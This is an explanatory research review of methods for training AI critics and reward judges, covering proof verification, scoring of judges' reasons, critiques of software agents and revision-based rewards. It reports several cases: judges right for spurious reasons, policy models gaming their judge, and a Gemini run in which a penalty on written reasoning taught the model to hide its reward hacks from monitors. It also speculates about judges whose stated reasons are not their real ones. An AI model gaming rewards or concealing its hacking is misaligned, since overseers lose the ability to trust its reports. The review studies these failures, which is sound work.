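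In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA describe a system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system is built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models and borrows much of DeepSeek's design, but the researchers used meta-verification only to make training data. About 52,000 of the 415,000 examples used to fine-tune one of their models showed a model assessing a critique or self-assessment. In reinforcement learning, they gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. Their result shows that a strong system can do without the self-assessment reward, but the reward may still help, since they don't compare their weights with DeepSeek's.

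To test their critics, Moshkov and colleagues collected 300 proofs and had a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decide which were right. They compared the original Nemotron model with one version fine-tuned on examples and another trained by reinforcement learning. Each model judged every proof eight times, and a panel accepted a proof only if every judgement was favourable.

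| Panel | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three models | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them. Combining the two therefore caught most of these errors, but it also rejected most of the right proofs. Those rejections did limited harm in the competition, because the system could keep revising a rejected proof, while accepting a wrong one ended the search. Adding the original model caught no further errors.

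One of the two remaining proofs had only a trivial fault. The other received full marks in all 24 judgements but was worthless, because it relied on a false symmetry and a counterexample refutes its conclusion.

The jury caught this proof, but on two IMO problems both it and NVIDIA's critics gave more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each. The total difference was only about two points, but it affected models from four companies. The jury may have missed other errors in the 300 proofs, so the true rate of wrong proofs accepted could be higher than 1.1%.

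Agreement is more dangerous when used as a reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions that matched the majority of its own attempts. At first this worked about as well as rewarding right answers, but after 150 training steps performance collapsed because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Separating the critique reward from the verdict

DeepSeek's formula multiplies the critique's quality by the accuracy of its score, so a good critique gets no reward if the score is completely wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmniVerifier-M1* why this can slow learning. Their critic judges whether an image matches a description and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the error. When the reward for the box depends on a correct verdict, a critic whose verdicts are often wrong gets few chances to learn where errors are.

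The loss is more than proportional. Suppose each training example gives a learning signal with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and the critic's verdict is right 60% of the time. Multiplying the two rewards cuts the average signal to 0.6. According to Zhang and colleagues' formula, the variance becomes

0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 1² = 0.84

The ratio of the squared average to the variance, which measures how clear the signal is, falls from 1 to 0.36/0.84, or 0.43.

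To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues made an extra copy of every flawed image and trained the critic only to locate the error in these copies. They rewarded its verdicts separately. This raised the scores of two models on a benchmark of image checking from 0.650 to 0.668 and from 0.654 to 0.680. Joint training with the multiplied reward raised them somewhat less, to 0.661 and 0.671, though the extra copies may explain part of the difference.

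The effect might be smaller for DeepSeek because it added the meta-verifier only after training an initial critic, whose scores were presumably already fairly accurate, and because a score that is half a point off still earns partial credit.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the AI grader with a simple rule that divides the area where the critic's box overlaps an annotator's box by the total area the two boxes cover. The rule trained the models about as well as an AI grader that compared written explanations, and calculating each reward took about a thousandth of the time. A critic can't raise its score under this rule with persuasive wording, but the rule requires images in which the errors and their locations are already known.

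### Labels from a formal proof checker

Mathematicians can get similarly firm labels from Lean, a program that mechanically checks proofs written in a formal language. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to prove about 17,800 theorems, writing each step in ordinary prose and Lean. The models couldn't see Lean's output, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. If Lean rejected a step, the researchers used another model call to decide whether the mathematics was wrong or only the formal notation. They marked the first mathematically wrong step and everything after it as incorrect. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

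They then trained a critic that reads only the prose. For a flawed proof, its reward is

0.7 × share of correct steps accepted × share of incorrect steps flagged + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

If the last two of a proof's six steps are incorrect and the critic flags only the sixth, its reward is 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65 instead of 1. Missing an error directly lowers the reward, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier could not ensure.

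A small open model trained this way labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 test proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solutions, reached 60.3%. The test favours the Lean labels because its proofs came from the same process as the Lean-labelled training data, but the model trained on Lean labels also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. On the fourth, the model trained on human labels scored 83.0 to its 74.9.

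Lean checks the formal steps exactly, but the labels for the prose contain errors. When another AI reviewed 60 steps labeled with the two most common types of mathematical error, it judged 26 sound. In many of these cases, Lean had probably rejected a correct step for a formal reason, and the model sorting the failures had misclassified it as a mathematical error. A critic trained on such labels would learn to flag some correct steps as wrong.

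The test set gave more evidence that advanced models make the same mistakes. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI each mislabelled between 20% and 28% of the proofs. If their errors were independent, all four would fail on less than one proof in 200 on average, but they all failed on 26. Some of these disagreements with the labels reflect the labelling rules, such as counting the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, rather than errors that the models overlooked. But one proof asserted a count without justifying it, and all four models missed the faulty step. Two accepted the whole proof and two objected only to the next step. A longer-trained version of the small critic flagged the faulty step.

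## AI judges scored on their reasons as well as their verdicts

The critic DeepSeek trained could get full reward for a correct score with invented reasons until a second checker began grading its critiques. The AI judges that developers use to train chatbots have the same weakness. Many of these reward models now write a short critique of two answers before choosing the better one. But developers usually reward only the choice, so a judge that picks at random is rewarded half the time, whatever reasons it gives.

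*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible. Reply A sympathises and offers three tips as a bulleted list. Reply B explains the role of the amygdala, a part of the brain, and tells the user to practise more. Reply A is better because it is kinder. An AI judge also picks A, but because bullet points are easier to scan. If developers train a chatbot on this judge's verdicts, the chatbot may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

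### Right verdicts with unsound reasons

To measure how often this happens, Lai and colleagues used pairs of answers with a known better answer and gave each pair a reference critique. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, picked out the factors that decided the matter in the reference critique and checked whether the judge had named them. A vague reason, such as "A is more detailed", did not count. They call the result spurious correctness:

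spurious correctness = right verdicts with reasons that don't match ÷ all right verdicts

They then compared two judges. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose open model, and RRM-32B is a larger model that its developers trained specifically to judge answers. On HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts and comments, RRM-32B chose correctly 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. But 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The shares of all pairs that they got right for the right reasons were therefore:

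- RRM-32B: 74.7% × 0.41 = 30.6%
- Qwen3-14B: 74.1% × 0.60 = 44.5%

Two other benchmarks showed the same pattern, with nearly equal accuracy but many more unsound reasons from RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues next used each judge to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each of the model's answers with one from a different model. The reward was 1 if the judge preferred the Qwen3-8B answer, and −1 if it didn't or if the answer was much too long. The rewards rose steadily with both judges. On separate tests of mathematics, science, coding, conversation and following instructions, the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. It had learned to produce answers that its judge preferred but that weren't better, which the judge's accuracy had not predicted.

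The two judges differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so this comparison alone can't show that unsound reasons caused the decline.

### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

Lai and colleagues' remedy, also called R-Align, gives a judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons match the reference critique, and 0 otherwise. They trained judges of two sizes this way, and others on verdicts alone for comparison. They then used each of these judges, and the untrained ones, to train Qwen3-8B. The first three columns of figures below are for HelpSteer3, and the last is the trained model's average score on eight other tests. Qwen3-8B scored 53.9 before this training.

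| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | Right for the right reasons | Average score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
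| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone made its verdicts slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. R-Align improved both its verdicts and its reasons. Verdict-only training hardly changed the 8B judge's reasons, so it doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse.

At both sizes, the model trained with the R-Align judge scored about two points higher than the one trained with the verdict-only judge, but the difference varied by test. With the 14B judges, R-Align raised scores by more than four points on each of two conversation tests, WildBench and Arena-Hard, which themselves rely on AI judges. It made no difference on a test of following instructions and slightly lowered the coding score. With the 8B judges, R-Align did worse than verdict-only training on following instructions (26.9 against 30.3).

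Lai and colleagues also report that, on HelpSteer3, the share of a judge's verdicts that were right for the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained model's average score, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. Much of this gap comes from RRM-32B, which had good accuracy, poor reasons and a very bad result. For the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.90 when reasons are checked and 0.81 for accuracy alone. Checking reasons still predicts better, and its lead is larger on the other two benchmarks, but six judges are too few to say by how much. As a counterexample, the 14B judge with the most unsound reasons produced a slightly better model than the untrained one did.

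### Who writes the reference critique

"Unsound" here means only that the judge's reasons differ from those in the reference critique. Suppose the losing answer contains a factual error and also ignores a word limit. If the reference mentions only the error and the judge mentions only the word limit, the judge's reason is true and relevant but counts as unsound. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it matters little in practice, because leading models such as GPT-5 usually gave reasons that matched the references.

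However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and decided whether other models' reasons matched them. It had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two benchmarks. Some of this may be skill, but a model is also likely to emphasise the same points when judging as it did when writing the references. Silva and colleagues list biases shared by a judge and the model grading it as an unsolved problem.

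People checked the matching on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts, and Gemini's decisions agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.90. For comparison, approving every item would give an F1 of 0.75 if about 60% of them matched, as on HelpSteer3 overall. The check didn't test whether the references were correct.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged three people's comments into one critique, so the reasons were basically human. The other two benchmarks had only verdicts, so Gemini was told which answer had won and had to explain why. It was instructed to cite tone, brevity or formatting if it found no more important difference. When Gemini made its own choices on PPE-Preference, one of these two benchmarks, it picked the official winner only 62.7% of the time, so for more than a third of the pairs it was probably defending a choice it would not have made. If the official verdict was wrong, the reference critique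 would give convincing reasons for preferring the wrong answer.

This approach doesn't strictly require a judge stronger than the one in training. A model may be able to explain a verdict it couldn't have reached alone, for example by finding the flaw in a proof once it is told that the proof fails. But someone still has to supply a trusted verdict, which isn't possible when an answer is too hard for any person or model to judge, and a fluent explanation wouldn't make a guess more reliable. R-Align can make a judge's reasons as good as its references, but it doesn't settle where to get references for the answers that most need supervision.

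### Reasons taken from human critiques

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, had GPT-5 split human comments from HelpSteer3 into single reasons, and kept the response pairs with three to seven reasons. They then asked 19 models for a verdict and their five most important reasons, and measured what share of the human reasons each model gave. Each reason from a model could match at most one human reason, so a broad complaint couldn't count several times.

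In one of their examples, a user wants advertisements for something called "Tips", which should tell people to play in advance and stay within a limit of 100. The human expert made four points:

- Answer A never mentions the name "Tips".
- Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Answer A goes over 100 characters.
- Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The expert preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. The larger model, o3, gave three of the four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them; it praised B for using emoji and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", but didn't check whether they were.

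Across the benchmark, o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but it gave a little over half as many of the human reasons. Even the best models gave only about 40% of them. People also notice different things, so a model's reasons can differ from the human ones without being bad. When the researchers had three people annotate each of 350 pairs of creative writing, they dropped 143 pairs because the annotators disagreed.

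Matching reasons seems fairly easy once a reference exists. Scores from a relatively weak Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, were almost identical. Writing a good reference is the hard part, and Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that people will have to do this for the foreseeable future.

They also used human reasons as a reward. If the judge's verdict is wrong, it gets nothing. If the verdict is right, it earns more for covering more of the human reasons and for listing them early. Suppose a person gave four reasons and the judge's list matches three of them, in first, third and fourth place. At each match, the formula takes the share of the list so far that has matched, then divides the total by the number of human reasons:

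(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) ÷ 4 = 0.60

If the same three reasons came third, fourth and fifth, the reward would be 0.36. This scoring discourages a judge from listing false alarms first, but false alarms after the last match do not lower the reward.

Judges trained with the combined reward gave 37% of the human reasons on HelpSteer3, up from 25% before training. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share to 21%. The verdict-only judge stopped checking details and often praised the winner without comparing it to the loser. Such one-sided praise rose from 18% of its reasons to 62%, while the combined reward almost eliminated it. The improvement barely carried over to creative writing, where the combined reward raised the share of human reasons from 24% to 25%, but verdict-only training lowered it to 17%.

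The judges that gave better reasons also gave better verdicts. On two benchmarks of difficult comparisons, a 14B judge trained with the combined reward averaged 82.9%, compared with 76.8% when the reward covered verdicts alone. When the researchers used a larger judge to train a chatbot, the chatbot scored 69.1% on creative writing with the combined reward and 62.0% without it. On other hard requests it scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

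### Stretching a small number of human critiques

Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to make 12,000 of them useful for 60,000 pairs. The other 48,000 pairs had only verdicts. They trained one model to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and another to mark each point as covered, missing or misstated. A critique's score is

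2 × covered ÷ (2 × covered + missing + 2 × misstated)

A critique that covers three of five checklist points and misses the other two scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it misstates those two points, it scores 6/10, or 0.60. Inventing a flaw unrelated to any point on the checklist doesn't lower the score, so this form of F1 penalizes only some false alarms.

The three methods treat a right verdict with bad reasons differently:

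| Method | Source of the reasons | Reward for a right verdict with no matching reasons | Reward for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align | Critiques that Gemini wrote or merged from human comments | 0 | 0 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Human critiques | 0 | 0 |
| EnGRICH | Checklists learned from human critiques | 1, with a bonus for good reasons | 0 |

None of the three rewards good reasons for a wrong verdict, so each also needs someone to judge the answers. They use graded critiques to improve that supervision rather than replace it.

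Li and colleagues kept training the checklist writer while they trained the judge. On pairs with human critiques, it was rewarded more if its checklists ranked the judge's critiques in the same order as a checklist taken from the human critique. On the other pairs, it was rewarded more if its checklists scored critiques with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. The second reward can teach it which points tend to accompany right verdicts, but it has to rely on what it learned from the human critiques to tell which of two right verdicts was a lucky guess.

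In tests by Li and colleagues, a 4B judge averaged 69.2% over seven benchmarks with EnGRICH and 65.9% with verdict-only training. A 12B judge averaged 70.3% with EnGRICH and 67.4% with verdict-only training. They also tested a reward for matching human reasons, similar to that of Wang, Liu and colleagues, and found it no better than verdict-only training. However, training with this reward could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while verdict-only training used all 60,000.

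Li and colleagues also measured how often the judge's reasons were unsound, using GPT-5.5 to compare its main arguments with a human critique. With the full method, 17.1% of the 12B judge's correct verdicts had unreliable critiques. That share rose to 22.1% when they removed the checklists from the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, so the checklists were also useful for pairs that people had not commented on. Chatbots trained with the EnGRICH judge scored 2.2 to 3.3 points higher on three tests than those trained with the verdict-only judge.

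EnGRICH therefore partly addresses the shortage of references, because people can criticise some answers and a model can apply their standards to others. But its verdicts and critiques all came from tasks that people can judge, so it is unclear whether a checklist learned from easy answers would include the points that matter in much harder ones.

### Complaints about software agents

AI judges also look for mistakes in the work of software agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), agents handled customer requests for a simulated shop or analysed data by writing code. Judges read each step of an agent's work and wrote a short critique if they thought it contained an error. For example, one judge objected that an agent had looked up a placeholder order number instead of the one the customer had given. People then graded these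 critiques.

Three data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, gave every complaint one of three labels:

- **Spot on:** the step contains an error and the critique explains it correctly.
- **Poor reasoning:** the step contains an error, but the explanation is wrong or inadequate.
- **Should not have flagged:** the step is fine.

All three annotators labelled the complaints about an initial 15 runs, and their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with more than two graders. This is much higher than the kappa of 0.28 for scientists deciding whether criticisms of *Nature*-family papers were correct. Each complaint was a short claim about one step. The annotators had practised together and discussed their differences, and unlike the judges, they could read the rest of the run and see how it turned out. Each of the remaining runs had only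 one annotator.

The table gives the labels for 1,131 complaints about 225 runs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B can do more or less reasoning before it responds, while Qwen3-235B does no separate reasoning.

| Judge and task | Complaints | Spot on | Poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, high effort, customer service | 375 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort, customer service | 425 | 34% | 24% | 42% |
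| Qwen3, customer service | 204 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS, high effort, coding | 55 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS, low effort, coding | 28 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3, coding | 44 | 43% | 34% | 23% |

The best judge depended on the task, with Qwen3 ahead on customer service and GPT-OSS on coding. For both tasks together, Qwen3 found the right place 87% of the time and also gave a good explanation 60% of the time. (Pisupati and colleagues' abstract gives slightly higher figures of about 88% and 65% for the strongest judge.)

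Of the complaints that pointed to a real error, 34% explained it badly. A grader who checked only the error's location would count those as successes.

More reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS mainly by preventing unwarranted complaints, which fell from 187 to 68. Complaints that were in the right place and well explained rose from 157 to 250. The number in the right place but poorly explained barely changed, from 109 with low effort to 112 with high effort, although Pisupati and colleagues write that poor reasoning also became less common. As a share of all complaints in the right place, poorly explained ones did fall, from 41% to 31%.

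The annotators looked only at what the judges had flagged, which took about 20 minutes per run for customer service and 30 for coding. Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate of two hours to annotate an agent's run from scratch on another coding benchmark. Because the annotators didn't search for errors that all the judges had missed, the data can measure the judges' precision but not their recall.

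The counts can be compared across judges because they all read the same runs. GPT-OSS with high effort and Qwen3 had almost the same overall precision (58% and 60%), but GPT-OSS made 250 spot-on complaints, compared with 148 from Qwen3. A developer who chose a judge by precision alone would pick Qwen3 and miss about 100 good complaints.

Pisupati and colleagues also tried using the grades to improve a judge without retraining it. They showed it 20 complaints that people had labelled spot on, then let it ask a customer-service agent to retry a step once. The agent completed slightly more tasks than it did when the judge saw no examples. Showing the judge bad complaints, or a mix of good and bad ones, made no significant difference.

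### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

All of these methods grade what a judge writes, which may not be what decided its verdict. The judge that preferred the bulleted reply could learn to write about sympathy while still choosing by bullet points. R-Align would then give it full reward whenever the better answer had bullet points.

Google has reported a case in which training changed what a model wrote more than what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words to do with reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring, became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2%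 to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the 26% is a fair measure of how much hacking increased, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty trained the model not to mention them. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

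The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. It also differs from training a judge to give good reasons. A model can avoid the word "hack" without doing anything else, but a judge can't reliably report that an advertisement exceeds 100 characters unless it counts them. A supervisor can check the count, and the complaint is useful even if the judge actually based its choice on the emoji.

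The real basis of the verdict matters more when developers train a chatbot on the judge's choices, because the chatbot will learn whatever those choices reward. A judge's verdicts can contradict its own reasons, as happened when Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for matching human reasons. Rewarding both reasons and verdicts seems to have improved the judge's choices. On RM-Bench, which includes tests of whether a judge is swayed by style, the 14B judge scored 86.7% with the combined reward, compared with 83.6% after verdict-only training.

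A more direct test would be to move the bullet points from the sympathetic reply to the clinical one and ask the judge again. If it then preferred the clinical reply, the sympathy it had praised could not have been the real reason for its first choice.

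## Critiques scored by the revisions they produce

A supervisor can also grade a critique without reading it or asking whether its reasons are sincere, by looking at what it does to the answer:

1. A model answers a question.
2. A critic writes a critique of the answer.
3. The first model, now acting as reviser, reads the critique and writes a new answer.
4. The critique's grade is the score of the new answer, or its gain over the old one.

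A critique that sounds expert but doesn't improve the answer gets no credit for improvement. One that misses a fatal error usually scores badly too, because the error remains after the revision. DeepSeek's meta-verifier couldn't penalise critiques for missing errors.

The fourth step is the hardest. A developer can test a revised program, and many mathematics problems have a known final answer. But for a summary or a research plan, someone has to decide whether the new version is better, which means judging answers again.

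### When another model judges the revision

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, left that decision to an AI judge. The reviser wrote five new answers for each critique, and the judge compared each with the original twice, swapping their order. If the revisions win six of the ten comparisons, tie two and lose two, the critique scores (6 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.7.

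They trained one critic on these scores and another on the same judge's direct choices between pairs of critiques. The first column of figures below shows the same kind of score, with GPT-4 as the judge. The other two show the percentage of problems solved after revision in two sets of math problems with known answers.

| Critic (Llama 3 8B) | Preference for the revision | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
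| None, the model just revises | 72.6 | 22.9 | 54.4 |
| Untrained | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 |
| Trained on choices between critiques | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 |
| Trained on revisions | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 |

On two of the three measures, the critic trained by direct grading was about as useful as no critic at all. The comparison with revision scoring isn't quite fair, because revision scoring used ten judgements per critique and a different training algorithm, but the gap is large.

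People's preferences between critiques also didn't reliably predict which revisions they would prefer. On 40 question-answering items, raters preferred the directly trained critic's critiques slightly more often (40% against 32.5%), but they more often preferred the revisions based on the other critic's critiques (47.5% against 37.5%). Yu and colleagues found that the directly trained critic tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions.

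### Repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

When the correct answers are known, the simplest reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Suppose two critics each criticise the same ten answers, five of which are right. The bold critic often demands changes, and the cautious one rarely does. The weights in the second column come from *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

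| Before and after revision | ReCrit weight | Bold critic | Cautious critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +1.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Right to right | +0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Right to wrong | −1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | −0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total right at the end | | 6 | 6 |
| Total ReCrit reward | | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Rewarding final correctness gives both critics a score of 6, although one corrected three wrong answers and made two right ones wrong, while the other left most answers unchanged. Rewarding the net gain in correct answers doesn't distinguish them either, because both gained one. The ReCrit weights give the more cautious critic a higher score. Xu and colleagues penalise answers that stay wrong only lightly, because a heavier penalty made the model change more right answers to wrong ones.

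ReCrit trains the model that answers and then responds to criticism, rather than the critic. The criticism comes from fixed templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check or express agreement. On multiple-choice science questions, a model rewarded for final correctness repaired 3.9% of its answers and spoiled 3.7%. Rewarding the four outcomes (repaired, spoiled, still right and still wrong) separately raised repairs to 7.5% and lowered spoiled answers to 3.3%. The full system gained 9 points after criticism, but it includes an extra model that reads the candidate answers and reasons about the question again, so some of that gain may come from the additional attempt.

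*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained critics on mathematics problems. Rewarding critics for the correctness of the final answer, or for its improvement over the original answer, made them too cautious. A third reward gave 1.0 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for preserving a right one and 0 otherwise, which made them too aggressive.

A little arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that urging a change always turns a wrong answer right and a right answer wrong. Under the final-correctness reward, a critic should urge a change whenever it thinks the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. Under the third reward, it stands to gain 1.0 or lose 0.2, so it should urge a change unless the answer is at least

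1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 0.2) = 83%

likely to be right. The answering model got 66% of the test problems right without a critic. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones should therefore leave them all alone under the first reward and challenge them all under the third. (Rewarding the gain leads to the same choices as rewarding final correctness, because it subtracts the same amount whatever the critic writes.) ReCrit's weights would put the threshold at 41%, which would make such a critic even more cautious.

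Changing the weights moves the threshold but doesn't directly teach the critic which answers are wrong. Xi and colleagues therefore first rewarded the critic for correct verdicts on the original answers. They then added a reward for successful revisions and kept a smaller one for verdicts. They mainly compared this with the method from *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards only revisions. On MATH problems, a small critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, up from 69.3% with the older method. Accuracy after revision rose much less, from 46.1% to 48.6%. Without a critic, accuracy was 36.9%.

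*RefCritic* (2025) also combines the two rewards, and its critic learned to identify the step where a solution went wrong without labels for individual steps. This is encouraging because a critic could earn both rewards without locating the flaw.

### A weak critic with a strong reviser

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested whether a critic can help a model that is better at the task than the critic is. They propose that a weak critic doesn't need to solve the problem if its feedback steers the stronger model in a useful direction, such as toward checking a missing condition.

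A 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised answers from a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family. After one round of criticism and revision, the larger model's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. With another pair of models, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems out of 60. The critic in that pair solved only 40% of the problems on its own.

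Jin and colleagues also compared good and bad critiques. For each question they chose one critique and reused it on all 16 of the strong model's answers. Where possible, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer right, and the "worst" was one that had turned a right answer wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one right answer among the 16.

| Critiques given to the strong model | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
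|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| The best critique, reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| A random critique, reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| The worst critique, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

Criticism has an advantage in this table because the strong model writes two answers per attempt with it and only one without. Eight attempts with criticism still solved more GPQA questions (86.4%) than 16 without it. In mathematics, eight attempts with criticism solved 85.0%, slightly fewer than the 86.7% solved by 16 without it.

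Jin and colleagues conclude that a good critique can help with other answers to the same question, perhaps by naming a common mistake or a forgotten condition. If so, it works partly as general advice. A reminder to check the units could improve many physics answers, even if the critic never noticed a units mistake in them. The supervisor would get better answers but wouldn't learn which original answers were flawed.

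The experiment is weak evidence that critiques transfer like this. The 16 answers included the one that the best critique was written for, and one success among them was enough to count the question as solved. The second row of the table already counted every question with a critique that had turned a wrong answer right, so the best critique's two-point lead on GPQA must come from questions where no critique had done that. GPQA is also multiple choice, so some of the best critiques may simply have named the right option.

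The IFEval results are better evidence for general advice. Even the worst critique raised the score by ten points compared with no critique, perhaps because any criticism makes the model reread its instructions. Jin and colleagues didn't test this explanation by asking the model to revise without a critique.

They also used the critiques for training, keeping a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness. The strong model, given the critique, then served as the teacher for a copy of itself that wasn't given the critique. They trained the copy to match the teacher's probabilities for each successive word of the original answer, so that it would behave as if it had already received a critique.

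This raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training but ended at 39.3%. Jin and colleagues present the method as suited to cases where reliable labels are unavailable, but their filter requires checking whether each revised answer is correct. The filter can also keep a critique of an answer that was already correct, as long as the revised answer is also correct.

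### Critiques damaged on purpose

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, studied which qualities make a critique useful. Trained annotators, many of them film-makers or designers, criticised AI-written captions of short videos, and a model rewrote each caption. The annotators kept editing the critique until the new caption was accurate.

The researchers then had language models damage these critiques in one of three ways. Suppose a critique says that a man is wearing black, not white:

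- **Inaccurate:** it now says he is wearing blue, or it gains a false point elsewhere.
- **Incomplete:** it no longer mentions his clothes.
- **Not constructive:** it says only that he isn't wearing white.

They trained a captioning model on each set. The table shows how closely each model's captions matched the wording of reference captions and how often the model distinguished a corrected caption from the original draft.

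| Critiques in the training data | Caption score | Recognised the better caption |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Not constructive | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| None, captions only | 12.0 | 50.9% |

Inaccuracy did the most harm on both measures, followed by incompleteness. However, each of the three kinds of damage removed most of the benefit that critiques brought to the captions, and the differences between them are small by comparison. The scores are also for captions the trained models wrote themselves, so they don't directly measure how much each kind of damage would harm an immediate revision.

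The critiques were also damaged to different degrees. The inaccurate critiques usually had one false point and the incomplete ones lacked one correction, while the non-constructive ones had every fix removed. When a critique had only one point to begin with, the researchers made the incomplete version by replacing that point with a statement that the caption needed no changes. This turned an omission into a false assurance, which probably made incompleteness look more harmful.

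The results suggest that graders should put accuracy first, at least when the reviser can't check the critique. A model that confuses black with white may well accept "blue" and write it into the caption. A critique that misses an error leaves the caption as it was, and one that points out an error without giving a fix still shows the reviser where to look. In mathematics, a capable reviser can recheck a disputed step and ignore a false alarm, so an omission may do more harm there.

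Constructiveness is the easiest of the three to grade because it's visible in the critique itself, but a constructive critique can be trivial. Cen and colleagues classified 47% of the critiques in one part of OpenAI's earlier dataset as not constructive. A critique that only corrected two spelling mistakes counted as constructive, while one that pointed out that a summary of global reactions had left out the African Union did not.

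### Credit for the reviser's work

A revision score measures the critic and the reviser together. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, revisions made without a critique already scored 72.6, so the best critic's 84.3 is an improvement of about 12 points. The same critics scored higher when stronger models did the revising. Subtracting the score for a revision made without a critique would remove much of the reviser's contribution from the critic's score.

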